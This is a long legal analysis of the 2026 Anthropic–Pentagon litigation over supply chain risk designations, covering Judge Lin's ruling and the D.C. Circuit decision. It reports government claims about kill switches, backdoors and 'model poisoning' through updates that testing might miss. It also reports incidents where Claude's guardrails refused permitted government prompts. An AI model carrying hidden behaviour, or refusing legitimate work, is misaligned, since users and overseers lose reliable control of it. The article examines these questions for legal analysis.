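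This account comes from sworn declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public sector business. Both have an interest in the outcome, but the Pentagon, which controls the systems in question, was well placed to contradict them and didn't try. Michael had mentioned an audit of the department's existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government never claimed that the audit had found any. Nor did anyone explain, even in outline, how a backdoor would work. Judge Lin took this silence as a concession that the main risk in the memo was "entirely unfounded".

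The technical facts also weaken Michael's point about an operational veto, because Anthropic could enforce its limits only through the contract. The company might never have found out that a commander had ignored a limit. If it had found out, it could have complained, sued or declined to supply the next model, but it could not have stopped the operation.

A military can reasonably worry about losing access to the next model. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that, a few days after the designation, Michael described the moment when defense leaders realized how much they depended on Anthropic and that they could lose access. The usual solution is to find a second supplier. A company that might one day decline to sell is an unreliable vendor, which Section 3252 does not cover.

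### From the kill switch to the poisoned update

The government changed its main argument within a week in March. On 17 March, Michael declared under oath that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. That day the government told the court that Anthropic was an "unacceptable risk" to military supply chains, according to Dawn's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says* (2026). In another declaration on 24 March, Michael discussed only the danger that Anthropic might tamper with a new version before delivering it. By the summer, government lawyers were calling the threat "model poisoning" and writing that real-time access to deployed models was "not DoW's true concern".

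Between the two declarations, on 19 March, the Pentagon gave Anthropic the reasoning behind its decision for the first time, including Michael's risk analysis, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit case. Five days later, Michael's central claim was gone.

Judge Lin counted the government's change of argument as evidence that its stated reasons were not the real ones. This is a little harsh, because Michael had mentioned the danger of new versions in his original memo, where he warned of an "unapproved, vendor-side modification". When their main argument failed, the lawyers relied on a secondary one instead, which was better than defending a claim they could not support. But courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency had when it made it, and Hegseth based this one on a memo whose main point was wrong.

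The government's most serious technical argument was about updates. Testers only learn how a model responds to the prompts they try, so a developer might be able to hide a bad response to a rare situation. Harlow, the government's lawyer, had this in mind when he contrasted a model with a rifle, which an army can take apart.

Judge Lin gave two reasons. First, the Pentagon tests each model on the specific scenarios it has in mind, and the government offered no evidence that those tests would miss deliberate tampering. Second, the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so if it is worried about an update, it can keep using the old model or buy from someone else. The second reason is stronger because the first depends on the evidence the government offered in this case. Another agency could bring expert evidence that testing often fails to find hidden behavior.

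Better evidence about testing would not have been enough, because the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Harlow did suggest one reason to single out Anthropic even if it is not an enemy. The company has strong moral views and trains its models to behave in particular ways, so it might build a new restriction into Claude without telling the Pentagon. This is easier to believe than a plot against the military, and a model that unexpectedly refused an order could get people killed whatever its maker intended. The D.C. Circuit majority took this kind of worry much more seriously when it reviewed the other designation. Under Section 3252, though, the supplier has to act maliciously or subvert the system. A secret restriction meant to frustrate the military might meet that test, but Judge Lin saw no sign that Anthropic had ever made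 one or planned to.

### The three incidents

To show that Anthropic was different from its competitors, the government relied on its public criticism and on three incidents.

In one incident in 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem, which was "now almost resolved", according to an email in the Pentagon's files. Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency suspected malice or even carelessness, or that it was unhappy with the fix.

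In Parloff's account, Harlow said that a guardrail had blocked a permitted use in this incident, and that the department feared the same thing happening where the safety of soldiers and civilians was at stake. The example is fair, because safety training does sometimes stop a model from doing legitimate work, and this should matter a great deal to a military buyer. But it is a reliability problem, and Anthropic had already taken steps to address it. Anthropic explained in its brief that it trains Claude Gov to handle classified material that the commercial version may refuse.

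In another incident, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael declared that the executive had "question[ed] the propriety" of the use. At the hearing, Judge Lin asked what the executive's question had been. Harlow said it was not suitable for the public record, but insisted that it concerned whether the use was right. He added that the vendor, too, had been alarmed just by being asked.

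Judge Lin wrote that it was unclear from the files whether the executive had been worried about morality, legality or Claude's ability to do the job. That is slightly generous to Anthropic, since "propriety" is an odd word for a technical doubt. But the government's version does not help the government's case much. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use of Claude before the government took any action against the company. If the executive had moral doubts, the company heard them and let the operation continue.

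Finally, Michael accused Anthropic of demanding an "approval role" in the chain of military decisions. He later explained that he meant the phone call for exceptions to the contract's limits, which the two sides had discussed on 4 December. Even on his account, the call would have loosened the limits, since the contract would otherwise have forbidden the use. The Pentagon had good reason to reject this arrangement, but it could do so by refusing to sign the contract.

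Harlow argued that the facts were stronger evidence together than separately. This is often true in security work, where officials rarely have proof of intent. The argument is weaker here because the incidents don't suggest concealment. In each one, Anthropic either had an ordinary technical problem or told someone openly what it thought.

### The steps Hegseth skipped

Section 3252 does not use the word "designation." It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from particular purchases for national security systems, or tell a contractor not to use a particular subcontractor. Ordinary rules for banning a contractor give the company notice and a formal way to object. Section 3252 has no such procedure. Judge Lin thought this was presumably because Congress expected most of the targets to be foreign enemies without due process rights. Congress put checks inside the government instead.

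Before excluding anyone, the Secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials. He must then determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also notify the relevant committees of Congress and explain in the notice which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work.

Hegseth wrote, in the words of the statute, that milder measures were not available, but he gave no reasons. His six identical notices to congressional committees did not discuss any alternatives. Michael later swore that the department had considered less restrictive means, but he did not name any. Judge Lin concluded that Hegseth had recited the requirement without meeting it.

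Hegseth had plenty of alternatives. In its brief, Anthropic listed the ordinary tools of a government buyer, such as ending a contract for convenience, negotiating with a main contractor to remove a subcontractor, and declining to award new work. It also suggested he could have limited the ban to projects with some connection to autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic made these points about the other designation, but they apply equally to this one.

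The government replied that its ordinary powers would not work when Anthropic was a subcontractor, because the Pentagon would have no direct contract to cancel. This was a sensible point, but Michael had not made it in his memo. Judge Lin added that ordinary rules seem to cover the problem, and cited one that stops contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to a company the government has banned. That rule may be less useful than she implied, because the government would first need grounds to ban Anthropic through the ordinary procedure, and the rule exempts standard commercial products. Still, the statute required Hegseth to consider these questions, and he left no evidence that he had.

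The risk assessment also came from the wrong person. DFARS's *Determination and notification* requires two senior officials to recommend an exclusion jointly, based on a risk assessment by the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic's assessment came from Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The requirement was not new, since the Federal Register (2013) contains it in an early version of the regulation.

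Michael said that after reorganizations in 2025 his office had taken over supply chain assessments involving AI because it had the expertise. His office may well understand AI better than the intelligence staff do, but nobody had changed the regulation, and he did not claim that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable. It mattered who did the assessment because Michael was also the Pentagon's negotiator, so he was judging how dangerous a company was while trying to get it to accept his terms. An intelligence official would have had less reason to mistake stubbornness in a negotiation for hostility, and would probably also know more about what adversaries do.

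The government argued that these errors were harmless. Judge Lin applied a strict test, under which a failure to follow required procedures is harmless only if it clearly made no difference. The government's lawyers had written that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action". Judge Lin thought that Hegseth might still have changed his mind if he had known more, and that Congress might have asked questions if he had told it more. It seems unlikely that he would have changed his mind, since he had announced that his decision was final. But deciding in advance should not excuse an official from following a required procedure.

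### Was the security concern a pretext?

An agency's decision is "arbitrary and capricious", and so unlawful, if its official explanation does not match what it was really doing. Courts rarely reach this conclusion, because officials are allowed to have several motives and to prefer one result before they study the question. Judge Lin relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the official explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census and wrote that agencies must give "genuine justifications for important decisions".

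Hegseth announced on Friday 27 February that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic, but Michael's memo supporting the designation is dated Monday 2 March, one business day later. Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. The only supporting document from before the announcement was a preliminary report by an outside vendor, dated 26 February, and Judge Lin found no evidence in it of the risks that Michael described.

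Government lawyers replied that a Secretary may have a preference in advance, citing *Biden v. Texas* (2022). In that case, the Supreme Court accepted a decision that an agency had reconsidered after its leaders made their wishes clear. But that agency had taken six weeks and had studied the question once before, while Michael had only a weekend. Speed alone would not prove pretext in a real emergency, but Hegseth was also requiring Anthropic to keep supplying the military for up to six months.

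On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the parties were "very close" to a deal. He also sent Anthropic new contract language that day, writing that he hoped it would work because he was "running out of time". According to Anthropic's complaint, which *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation* reproduces, Hegseth's office sent the letter announcing the designation at 8:48 that evening. The timing is strange, because it means that for most of the day Michael was negotiating with Anthropic even though Hegseth had signed a finding, not yet sent to the company, that it was a danger to national security.

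Michael may have been using the threat of designation to get Anthropic to sign before the letter went out. That would fit the ultimatum of 24 February. It would also weaken the First Amendment claim but help Anthropic under Section 3252. Nobody who feared that a supplier would secretly sabotage its software would be reassured by the supplier's signature on a contract, especially if the contract gave the military more ways to use that software. Whether Hegseth wanted to silence Anthropic or make it sign, he was using the statute for something other than preventing sabotage.

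The email was not among the documents that the Pentagon had officially considered, and courts usually review only those. Judge Lin admitted it under an exception for bad faith, but wrote that she would have reached the same conclusion without it. An appeals court could therefore disagree about the exception and still uphold her ruling based on the timing, the missing steps and the changing explanations.

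### Why the government had to give notice first

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take away a person's liberty or property "without due process of law", and companies count as persons for this purpose. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, a claim based on a damaged reputation also requires the loss of some legal right. The Supreme Court's leading example is *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief posted notices in liquor stores forbidding the sale of alcohol to a named woman. The notices shamed her and took away her legal right to buy alcohol.

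Anthropic could show both kinds of harm. The government had officially labeled it an adversary, and the President had accused it of putting American lives at risk. It had also lost the right to compete for government work on the same terms as everyone else. The government argued that Anthropic's reputation could not have suffered because its revenue had grown between April and June. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company since March. She also rejected the argument that some agencies had been slow to cut Anthropic off, because the relevant question was what the orders required.

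The judge used the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what process the government owed. Under that test, a court weighs the importance of what the person stands to lose, the chance that the existing procedure will produce a mistake (and how much a better procedure would help), and the government's interest in keeping the existing procedure. Anthropic had a lot to lose, and national security is as strong an interest as a government can have, so the result depended on the chance of a mistake and on whether the Pentagon needed to hurry.

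The Pentagon had made a mistake that Anthropic could have corrected in a short letter. Michael believed that the company could access a model already in use. The government also had no good reason to act before hearing from Anthropic. It had dropped its claim about interference during operations, and the Pentagon would decide for itself when to install any future model, so waiting a few weeks for a reply would have created no new danger. Courts allow the government to act first when a company might respond to news of a designation by destroying evidence or moving money out of reach, but nobody suggested that Anthropic would do so.

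A D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier supported this part of Judge Lin's ruling. The Pentagon had put Hesai, which makes laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings, on a public list of "Chinese military companies", making it ineligible for certain government contracts, grants and loans. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that the Pentagon should have shown the company its unclassified evidence and let it respond before making the listing final.

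The Pentagon defended itself in that case much as it did against Anthropic. It argued that national security justified acting without notice, and that companies might use a warning to hide their foreign ties. Garcia replied that the government needs a specific reason for skipping notice, and that it had not explained how a warning would help a publicly traded company that already knew the Pentagon was interested in it. The Pentagon also argued that Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the result. The judges did not require Hesai to do so, because they could not assume that a response would have made no difference when the company had no chance to give one.

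*Hesai* did not bind Judge Lin, whose court answers to the Ninth Circuit, but she saw "no principled basis" for treating Section 3252 differently. Anthropic's case is in some ways the stronger of the two, because its answer refuted the main argument against it as soon as the company could give one, while Hesai never showed that its answer would have mattered. Hegseth had threatened the designation to Amodei in person three days earlier, which the government could call a warning, but he told Amodei only that the Pentagon wanted a different contract. He did not mention kill switches or backdoors, so Anthropic had no accusation to rebut. Hesai also knew that the Pentagon was scrutinizing it, but that did not excuse the Pentagon, because the company had not seen the evidence behind the new decision.

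The comparison is less helpful for a supplier that the government excludes without announcing it. Congress requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of the list that Hesai was on, so the law itself causes the damage to a listed company's reputation. Section 3252 doesn't require publication. It lets the Secretary limit what he discloses about an exclusion when disclosure would endanger national security, and it restricts the supplier's right to challenge him if he does. Anthropic was publicly stigmatized because Hegseth and Trump announced their decisions on social media, and the government later filed its whole record on the court's public docket. Judge Lin accepted that many exclusions under the statute could be lawful without notice, for instance when the threat is urgent or the target is a foreign actor with no constitutional rights. A domestic company that lost its contracts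 without publicity might find it harder to prove the reputational half of its claim.

Hesai stayed on the list even though it won, because the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left it in force in the meantime, as it had done in earlier cases about groups on the government's terrorism list. Harlow had asked Judge Lin to do the same if she found fault with the procedure, saying the department would probably correct its mistakes and reach the same decision. She set the designation aside instead, because correcting the procedure would not make Anthropic's conduct fit the definition of a supply chain risk.

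## Does the ruling give developers a right to refuse a use?

Judge Lin protected Anthropic's right to talk about its limits on government use of Claude, and she stopped the government from treating the company as a saboteur for having them. She did not give Anthropic any right to sell Claude to the military on those terms. Open Magazine's *AI, Arms & the First Amendment* (2026), an article in an Indian news weekly, is therefore right only in a limited sense when it concludes that the court "protected the company's right to draw its two red lines".

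Elsewhere in the article, Open Magazine is more careful. It notes that Judge Lin found no constitutional right to supply AI to the military, did not make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's limits and gave Amodei no authority over defense policy. It also concedes that she did not decide whether a private company can "tell the world's most powerful military how it may fight". She did not need to, because the Pentagon was always free to stop using Claude.

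### Four separate rights

A "right to refuse a use" could mean several things, and Judge Lin treated them differently.

| Right | What Judge Lin did |
|---|---|
| To criticize the government, even while negotiating with it | Upheld it |
| To decline a contract term | Assumed it |
| To keep the contract after declining | Denied it, though Anthropic had not claimed it |
| To be free of wider punishment | Upheld it, under conditions |

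Nobody asked the judge to decide whether Anthropic could decline the "all lawful uses" term. Companies routinely decline contract terms, and her analysis assumes that Anthropic could too. The main threat to that freedom was Hegseth's warning that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. He never did, so she had no reason to rule on whether he could have.

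Judge Lin was explicit that Anthropic had no right to remain a supplier. In the August ruling she called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and wrote that her relief would not stop the government from lawfully ending its contracts with the company. Parloff reports that James Harlow, the government's lawyer, said at the July hearing that the department was already winding down its use of Claude and expected to finish by 30 September. Judge Lin did nothing to prevent this. Her due process ruling protects the chance to compete for federal work but does not give a company the right to win it. Open Magazine suggests that if Anthropic wins in court and still loses the defense market, the lesson may be that a developer cannot keep both its principles and its Pentagon business.

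Protection from wider punishment is the most useful part of the ruling for other developers, but each legal ground for it has limits. The First Amendment helps only if the government was punishing speech. Due process requires the government to give notice and consider a reply, after which it may go ahead anyway. Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252 would protect a developer that refused a term, whether or not it said anything in public, but only against a designation under that statute.

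### Is a usage limit itself speech?

Judge Lin wrote that Anthropic engaged in protected speech by "informing DoW, privately and publicly, of its redlines" and of its reasons for them. She did not decide whether the First Amendment also protects a term of sale that imposes those limits, such as a clause that forbids a customer to use a model for surveillance.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, welcomed the ruling. But its *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes that the court had not settled whether a company's choices about how others may use its technology are "protected speech in their own right".

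Judge Lin's reasoning leans slightly against a right to refuse a use. The government's main defense was that it would have acted over the contract position alone, and she rejected it because the government had not proved it. If refusing the term had itself been protected speech, the government would have been admitting to a First Amendment violation, and she would not have needed to examine its evidence. She seems to have assumed, at least for the sake of argument, that the First Amendment does not bar the government from acting against a company purely because of its contract position.

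EFF is less careful when it praises the judge for recognizing the danger of letting the government punish a company "for refusing to allow its technology to be used for mass surveillance". She held that a refusal was no basis for a Section 3252 designation, but her First Amendment holding was about criticism. EFF also writes that the government cannot punish a company for its preferences about "unconstitutional uses" of its technology. But the Pentagon had asked only for lawful uses, and the harder question is what happens when a developer refuses to allow a legal use.

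EFF had asked for a broader ruling. In June it joined a brief by FIRE (2026), a free speech organization, as did the libertarian Cato Institute and two other groups. They argued that people at Anthropic choose the values they train Claude on, so Claude's answers and refusals express those people's judgments, and that the usage policy reinforces the same judgments. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that the First Amendment protects the expressive choices of online platforms. The brief concludes that the government cannot make a developer remove its safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper what to print.

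If a court accepted this, the refusal would be protected even if the developer never spoke to a journalist. The most obvious problem with the theory is that Anthropic's military limits existed only in its written terms, so accepting "all lawful uses" would not have changed Claude's output. Parloff reported that Harlow told Judge Lin the department had never asked for a special model and only wanted to use the existing one without outside limits. That is hard to describe as compelled speech. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests would be a much better example.

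The newspaper comparison also has a weakness, because the government can decline to subscribe to a paper even though it cannot dictate what the paper prints. And the theory fits some uses of AI badly. FIRE imagines the Pentagon telling Claude to pick targets, choose weapons and launch strikes without human involvement, and calls this forcing Claude to "express ideas". Choosing a target might involve something like an opinion, but launching a missile does not communicate one. FIRE's surveillance example is more troubling. In it, the Pentagon has a developer remove a safeguard so that a model can unmask anonymous critics of the government. But the critics' speech is more obviously at risk there than the developer's.

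The theory could also protect choices that people who like Anthropic's limits might dislike. FIRE quotes a law review article by Gilad Abiri, who wrote that a law requiring AI companies to train their models on particular constitutional principles could count as compelled speech. A developer with no interest in privacy could use the same argument against a law that made it build in safeguards against surveillance. A law that restricted only the government's own use of AI would not raise this problem. Judge Lin did not need to decide any of this to rule for Anthropic, and she was probably wise not to try.

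### Other claims she left undecided

Anthropic also claimed that the government had discriminated against its speech based on the subject (content discrimination) and the opinion expressed (viewpoint discrimination). Judge Lin stated in a footnote that she did not rule on either theory.

This could matter to a developer that the government hasn't singled out. Hegseth promised in his post to move to "a better and more patriotic service". Suppose the Pentagon wrote a preference for patriotic models into its bidding rules, and a developer lost a contract because its model was too critical of American foreign policy. The developer would struggle to prove retaliation, because officials would have written the rule before they had heard of the company. The company would instead object that the rule favors one set of opinions. FIRE argued that, even where national security is involved, courts should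 apply strict scrutiny to the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic, which would require the government to show a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn measure. Judge Lin did not indicate how she would apply that standard to a purchasing rule, and a court might well give the government more freedom to decide what kind of product it wants.

In the same footnote, the court leaves open a claim of retaliation for petitioning the government. The First Amendment protects the right to petition for "a redress of grievances", which includes going to court. Anthropic's lawsuits cannot have been the petition at issue, because it filed them after the government had issued all the orders. But the open question matters to any developer that sues an agency if the agency then stops dealing with it.

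Such a developer could still bring a claim under the ordinary retaliation test. A lawsuit about the limits on military AI is at least as public as a newspaper interview, and Judge Lin would probably have counted it as protected activity. But the developer would have difficulty proving that officials would have acted differently without the lawsuit, since they can easily say that they avoid suppliers who are hard to work with. Anthropic is better placed than other developers because it already has a permanent injunction, which Judge Lin justified partly by the need to "guard against further retaliatory actions".

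She also declined to decide whether Anthropic's existing contracts were property that the government could not take without due process. Her due process ruling depended instead on the damage to Anthropic's reputation, so a developer that loses a contract without publicity, and therefore without such damage, can't cite the ruling for a right to a hearing.

### Four cases

How much the ruling would help another developer depends mainly on whether that developer spoke publicly and how severely the government acted against it. The cases below are based on the assumption that a court follows Judge Lin's reasoning.

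If a developer told the Pentagon in a private meeting that it wouldn't accept "all lawful uses", never mentioned this to the press, and lost its contract a month later, it would almost certainly lose in court. It could bring a claim, because Judge Lin counted private explanations as speech. But the Pentagon would reply that it needed a model without usage limits and the developer wouldn't sell one, which would fully explain buying elsewhere. Anthropic could show that the orders went far beyond anything the disagreement required, but this developer could not, because the Pentagon only ended its contract. The developer probably also wouldn't have angry posts to show the judge, or a memo complaining about its press statements.

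The outcome is harder to predict if the developer publishes its reasons before it loses the contract. A court would probably apply the Pickering test. Parloff reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, accepted at the hearing that the test could apply to ordinary procurement decisions.

Judge Lin thought that ending a single contract could violate the First Amendment. When Harlow would not rule out a future argument that the government may terminate a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, she wrote that the argument "is already foreclosed". Her comment addressed a hypothetical she did not need to decide, so it carries less weight than her holdings. She had also asked Harlow about a government that ended the defense contracts of everyone who had ever criticized the President, on the ground that critics might be anti-American. According to Parloff, Harlow answered that Pickering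 would still apply and that the result would depend on the facts the government could present. The government would presumably defend a real case this way, by describing the criticism as a reason for distrust.

Few cases involve only one motive, however. A developer that publicly refuses a term gives the Pentagon both a motive to retaliate and a good reason to leave. The Pentagon could point to Hegseth's January memorandum on "any lawful use" terms, a written policy unrelated to the developer's opinions. FIRE argued in a footnote that even an ordinary decision to stop contracting with Anthropic was "highly suspect", because of the obvious retaliatory motive. But a bad motive is not enough if the Pentagon would have ended the contract over the refusal anyway. The developer would need evidence that the term was not the real reason, such as the Pentagon letting a quieter competitor keep the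 same limits, or officials being about to renew the contract until an article appeared.

Publicity therefore has some legal value. Calvert observed that Judge Lin cited Anthropic's decision to go public with its disagreement in the March injunction, and that going public significantly strengthened the company's case. This is slightly odd, because a company that keeps its limits quietly may be easier for the military to work with but has a weaker claim if the military acts against it. The government could also fairly complain that any supplier about to lose a contract might issue a press release and then sue. The rule that the government wins if it would have acted anyway is supposed to prevent this, and usually should when the developer has lost only a contract.

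The ruling most helps a developer that publicly refuses a use and then faces a government-wide ban, because the government can't easily claim to be acting as a customer when it imposes one. But Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that the president lacked the power to issue such a ban, because the company had cited four procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded whatever authority the Constitution gives him.

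The ban was unlawful because it punished speech and came without notice. A president could avoid both faults by warning the developer, considering its reply and issuing a soberly worded order with some connection to security. The developer would then have a much harder case. Anthropic also won against nine agencies, including the Pentagon, under a statute that forbids agencies from imposing sanctions the law doesn't authorize. But Judge Lin based that holding on the constitutional violations, so it would not help a developer that could not prove one. She rejected the same claim against five other agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because they had taken steps to comply with the ban without clearly making a final decision. Those five still lost on the constitutional claims.

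A developer that refused a use without comment and then faced a government-wide ban would have trouble proving retaliation. It could still have a due process claim if the government had publicly called it a danger to the country, because that claim does not depend on anything the developer said.

In the last case, the developer refuses without public comment, and the Pentagon builds a careful record before designating it under Section 3252. If the Pentagon followed every step that Hegseth skipped, considered the developer's reply before acting, and never mentioned the press, most of the arguments that won Anthropic's case would be unavailable. The developer would have to rely on the definition of a supply chain risk.

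If the refusal is the only evidence, the developer should still win. Judge Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms", and better paperwork would not change that. She described the statute as excluding "overt, public positions", so the government might argue that a private refusal is different. That argument would be weak, because the Pentagon knows about a limit that a developer has stated to it directly. According to Parloff, Mongan told Judge Lin that the Pentagon had no viable way to lawfully designate Anthropic on a second attempt.

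But a careful record would probably contain more than a refusal. It might show that engineers had found an undisclosed restriction in a model the developer delivered, or include intelligence that executives had discussed adding one. Judge Lin did not say how strong an "articulable basis" for expecting sabotage must be, and because courts usually defer to the military, a modest amount of real evidence might be enough. The Pentagon could also avoid her reading of Section 3252 by using Section 4713, under which the D.C. Circuit upheld its exclusion of Claude in September.

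### Whom the ruling binds

As a federal trial court decision, Judge Lin's ruling binds the parties to the case but not other judges, even those in the same courthouse. They may adopt her reasoning if they find it persuasive. Her injunction restrains the agencies that acted against Anthropic only in how they treat Anthropic. Another developer could not enforce it and would have to bring its own lawsuit, with its own evidence of what officials were thinking.

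The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the San Francisco case as closed on 27 August, which means only that the trial court had finished with it. *US judge's forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation not courts' final word* (Whitford, 2026) described the dispute the next day as "far from resolved", because of the related litigation and possible appeals. An appeal could help or hurt other developers. If the Ninth Circuit adopted Judge Lin's reasoning in a published opinion, federal trial judges across the western states would have to follow it. If it reversed her, her ruling would be of little use to developers.

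The September decision already has more weight as precedent because it comes from an appeals court. Unless the full D.C. Circuit grants Anthropic's request for a rehearing and changes the decision, it will govern every later challenge to a Section 4713 designation, wherever the developer is based, because those challenges must start in that court. A California company that loses a contract or faces a Section 3252 designation can sue in San Francisco and hope that the judge agrees with Judge Lin. If the Pentagon uses Section 4713 instead, the company must bring its challenge in Washington. By choosing the statute, the government has some control over which court hears the case.

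## Why did an appeals court uphold a second designation a month later?

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation on 25 September mainly because that statute defines a supply chain risk more broadly than Section 3252 does. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that the broader definition covers a supplier that restricts its own product openly and with good intentions. The two judges had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report by the AI news site Bot Mutiny that quotes many passages of the opinion. The wording doesn't fully explain the result, because Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson interpreted the same statute and would have ruled for Anthropic. The majority also gave the Pentagon the benefit of the doubt on events that Judge Lin had read in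 the company's favor.

### What Section 4713 allows

Congress passed Section 4713 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It lets the head of an agency refuse to buy information technology from a risky supplier and bar other contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency. Hegseth's order covers only the Pentagon's purchases, but the heads of other agencies have the same power over theirs. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, called the law "rarely used" and contrasted the Pentagon's use of it with winding down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement.

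Agency heads must normally notify a supplier and let it respond before deciding whether to exclude it. They must then record in writing which kinds of exclusion they are authorizing. They must also find that the supply chain risk makes this step necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, they may postpone the notice until they have dealt with the emergency. Hegseth relied on that exception.

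The definition of risk differs by a few words from the one in Section 3252, which the law firm Goodwin (2026) set out in a March bulletin.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", "extract data" or "otherwise manipulate" |
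| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" a system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Required in advance, except in an emergency |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

In most disputes with an agency, a trial judge rules before an appeals court reviews the case. For Section 4713, Congress sent suppliers directly to the D.C. Circuit and barred every other court from reviewing an exclusion. This quickly produces one reading of the statute for the whole country, but no trial judge examines the evidence first, and judges elsewhere cannot reach a different answer.

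### How the majority found a risk

Judge Katsas began with the words "any person" in Section 4713. Much of Judge Lin's reasoning concerned why an American company that states its terms openly is not an adversary, but Section 4713 does not require an adversary. Under that section, the supplier itself can be the source of the danger.

He then read "manipulate" neutrally, to cover any case where a company shapes how a product works, whatever its motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

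Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and the D.C. Circuit majority described this training in some detail. Anthropic has blocked Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains the model to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei has said that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Many customers would find that reassuring, but a military buyer could reasonably take it as a warning that the model might refuse some requests. Katsas could quote Anthropic's own statements for this part of the argument, so he hardly needed Michael's memo.

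The last step in the court's reasoning depended on the word "deny". A model that declines a task denies the user that function, so a developer that trains its model to decline tasks creates a risk of the kind Congress described.

The majority cited two further facts as evidence that the risk was real. Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion", and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. According to news reports that Anthropic put into the record, this was the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a software contractor, about the role its technology played. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop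 working". Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. The majority considered it sufficient that the episode had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

Anthropic had a good answer to Michael's fear about software that suddenly stops working, because it has no back door or remote kill switch. That fact had badly damaged the government's case in San Francisco but did little damage in Washington. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude in training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas had signaled this view at the oral argument in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him telling the courtroom to "forget about" the kill switch and the angry rhetoric, because the Pentagon would still be concerned that the "model is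 unpredictable."

The point about amber is a good one, because AI models improve so quickly that an army that refused every update for a year would be using an obsolete product. But as Axios noted, AI models in general are opaque, not just Claude. Other leading developers also train their models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, all of these developers seem to create a covered risk, and so might a company that sells the government a database with certain searches disabled.

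The majority could reply that meeting the definition is not enough, since the Secretary must also find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is available. Those requirements would limit the Secretary if judges examined the findings closely. Here, the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid "the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of asking how each of the Pentagon's main contractors might use Claude. A complete ban is nearly always quicker and simpler than a partial one, so this reasoning would justify one in nearly every case. It also seems inconsistent with the statute, which requires that milder measures be unavailable, not merely inconvenient.

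### What a signature would have changed

Hegseth had been willing to keep using Claude if Anthropic signed the "all lawful uses" term. The two limits existed only in the contract, so the Pentagon would then have received the same opaque model, with the same constitution and tendency to refuse some requests. This makes it hard to see Claude's training as the reason for the exclusion, even though the majority gave it much weight.

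This is less of a problem for the majority's theory than for the one the government offered Judge Lin. A saboteur's promise is worthless because a saboteur would lie. But if Anthropic is the principled company Katsas described, its promise to permit every lawful use would be decent evidence that it wouldn't train a future Claude to resist one, and its refusal to promise would be some evidence that it might. Sharon Swingle, who argued the case for the government, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

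That prediction is plausible, but Anthropic's record is evidence against it. The company had been loosening its terms for the military, and by February it was insisting on only two of its many restrictions. If the models are equally opaque and the developers all train in some refusals, the theory also has the uncomfortable consequence that a supplier becomes a national security risk by not accepting the Pentagon's contract.

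### Judge Henderson's dissent

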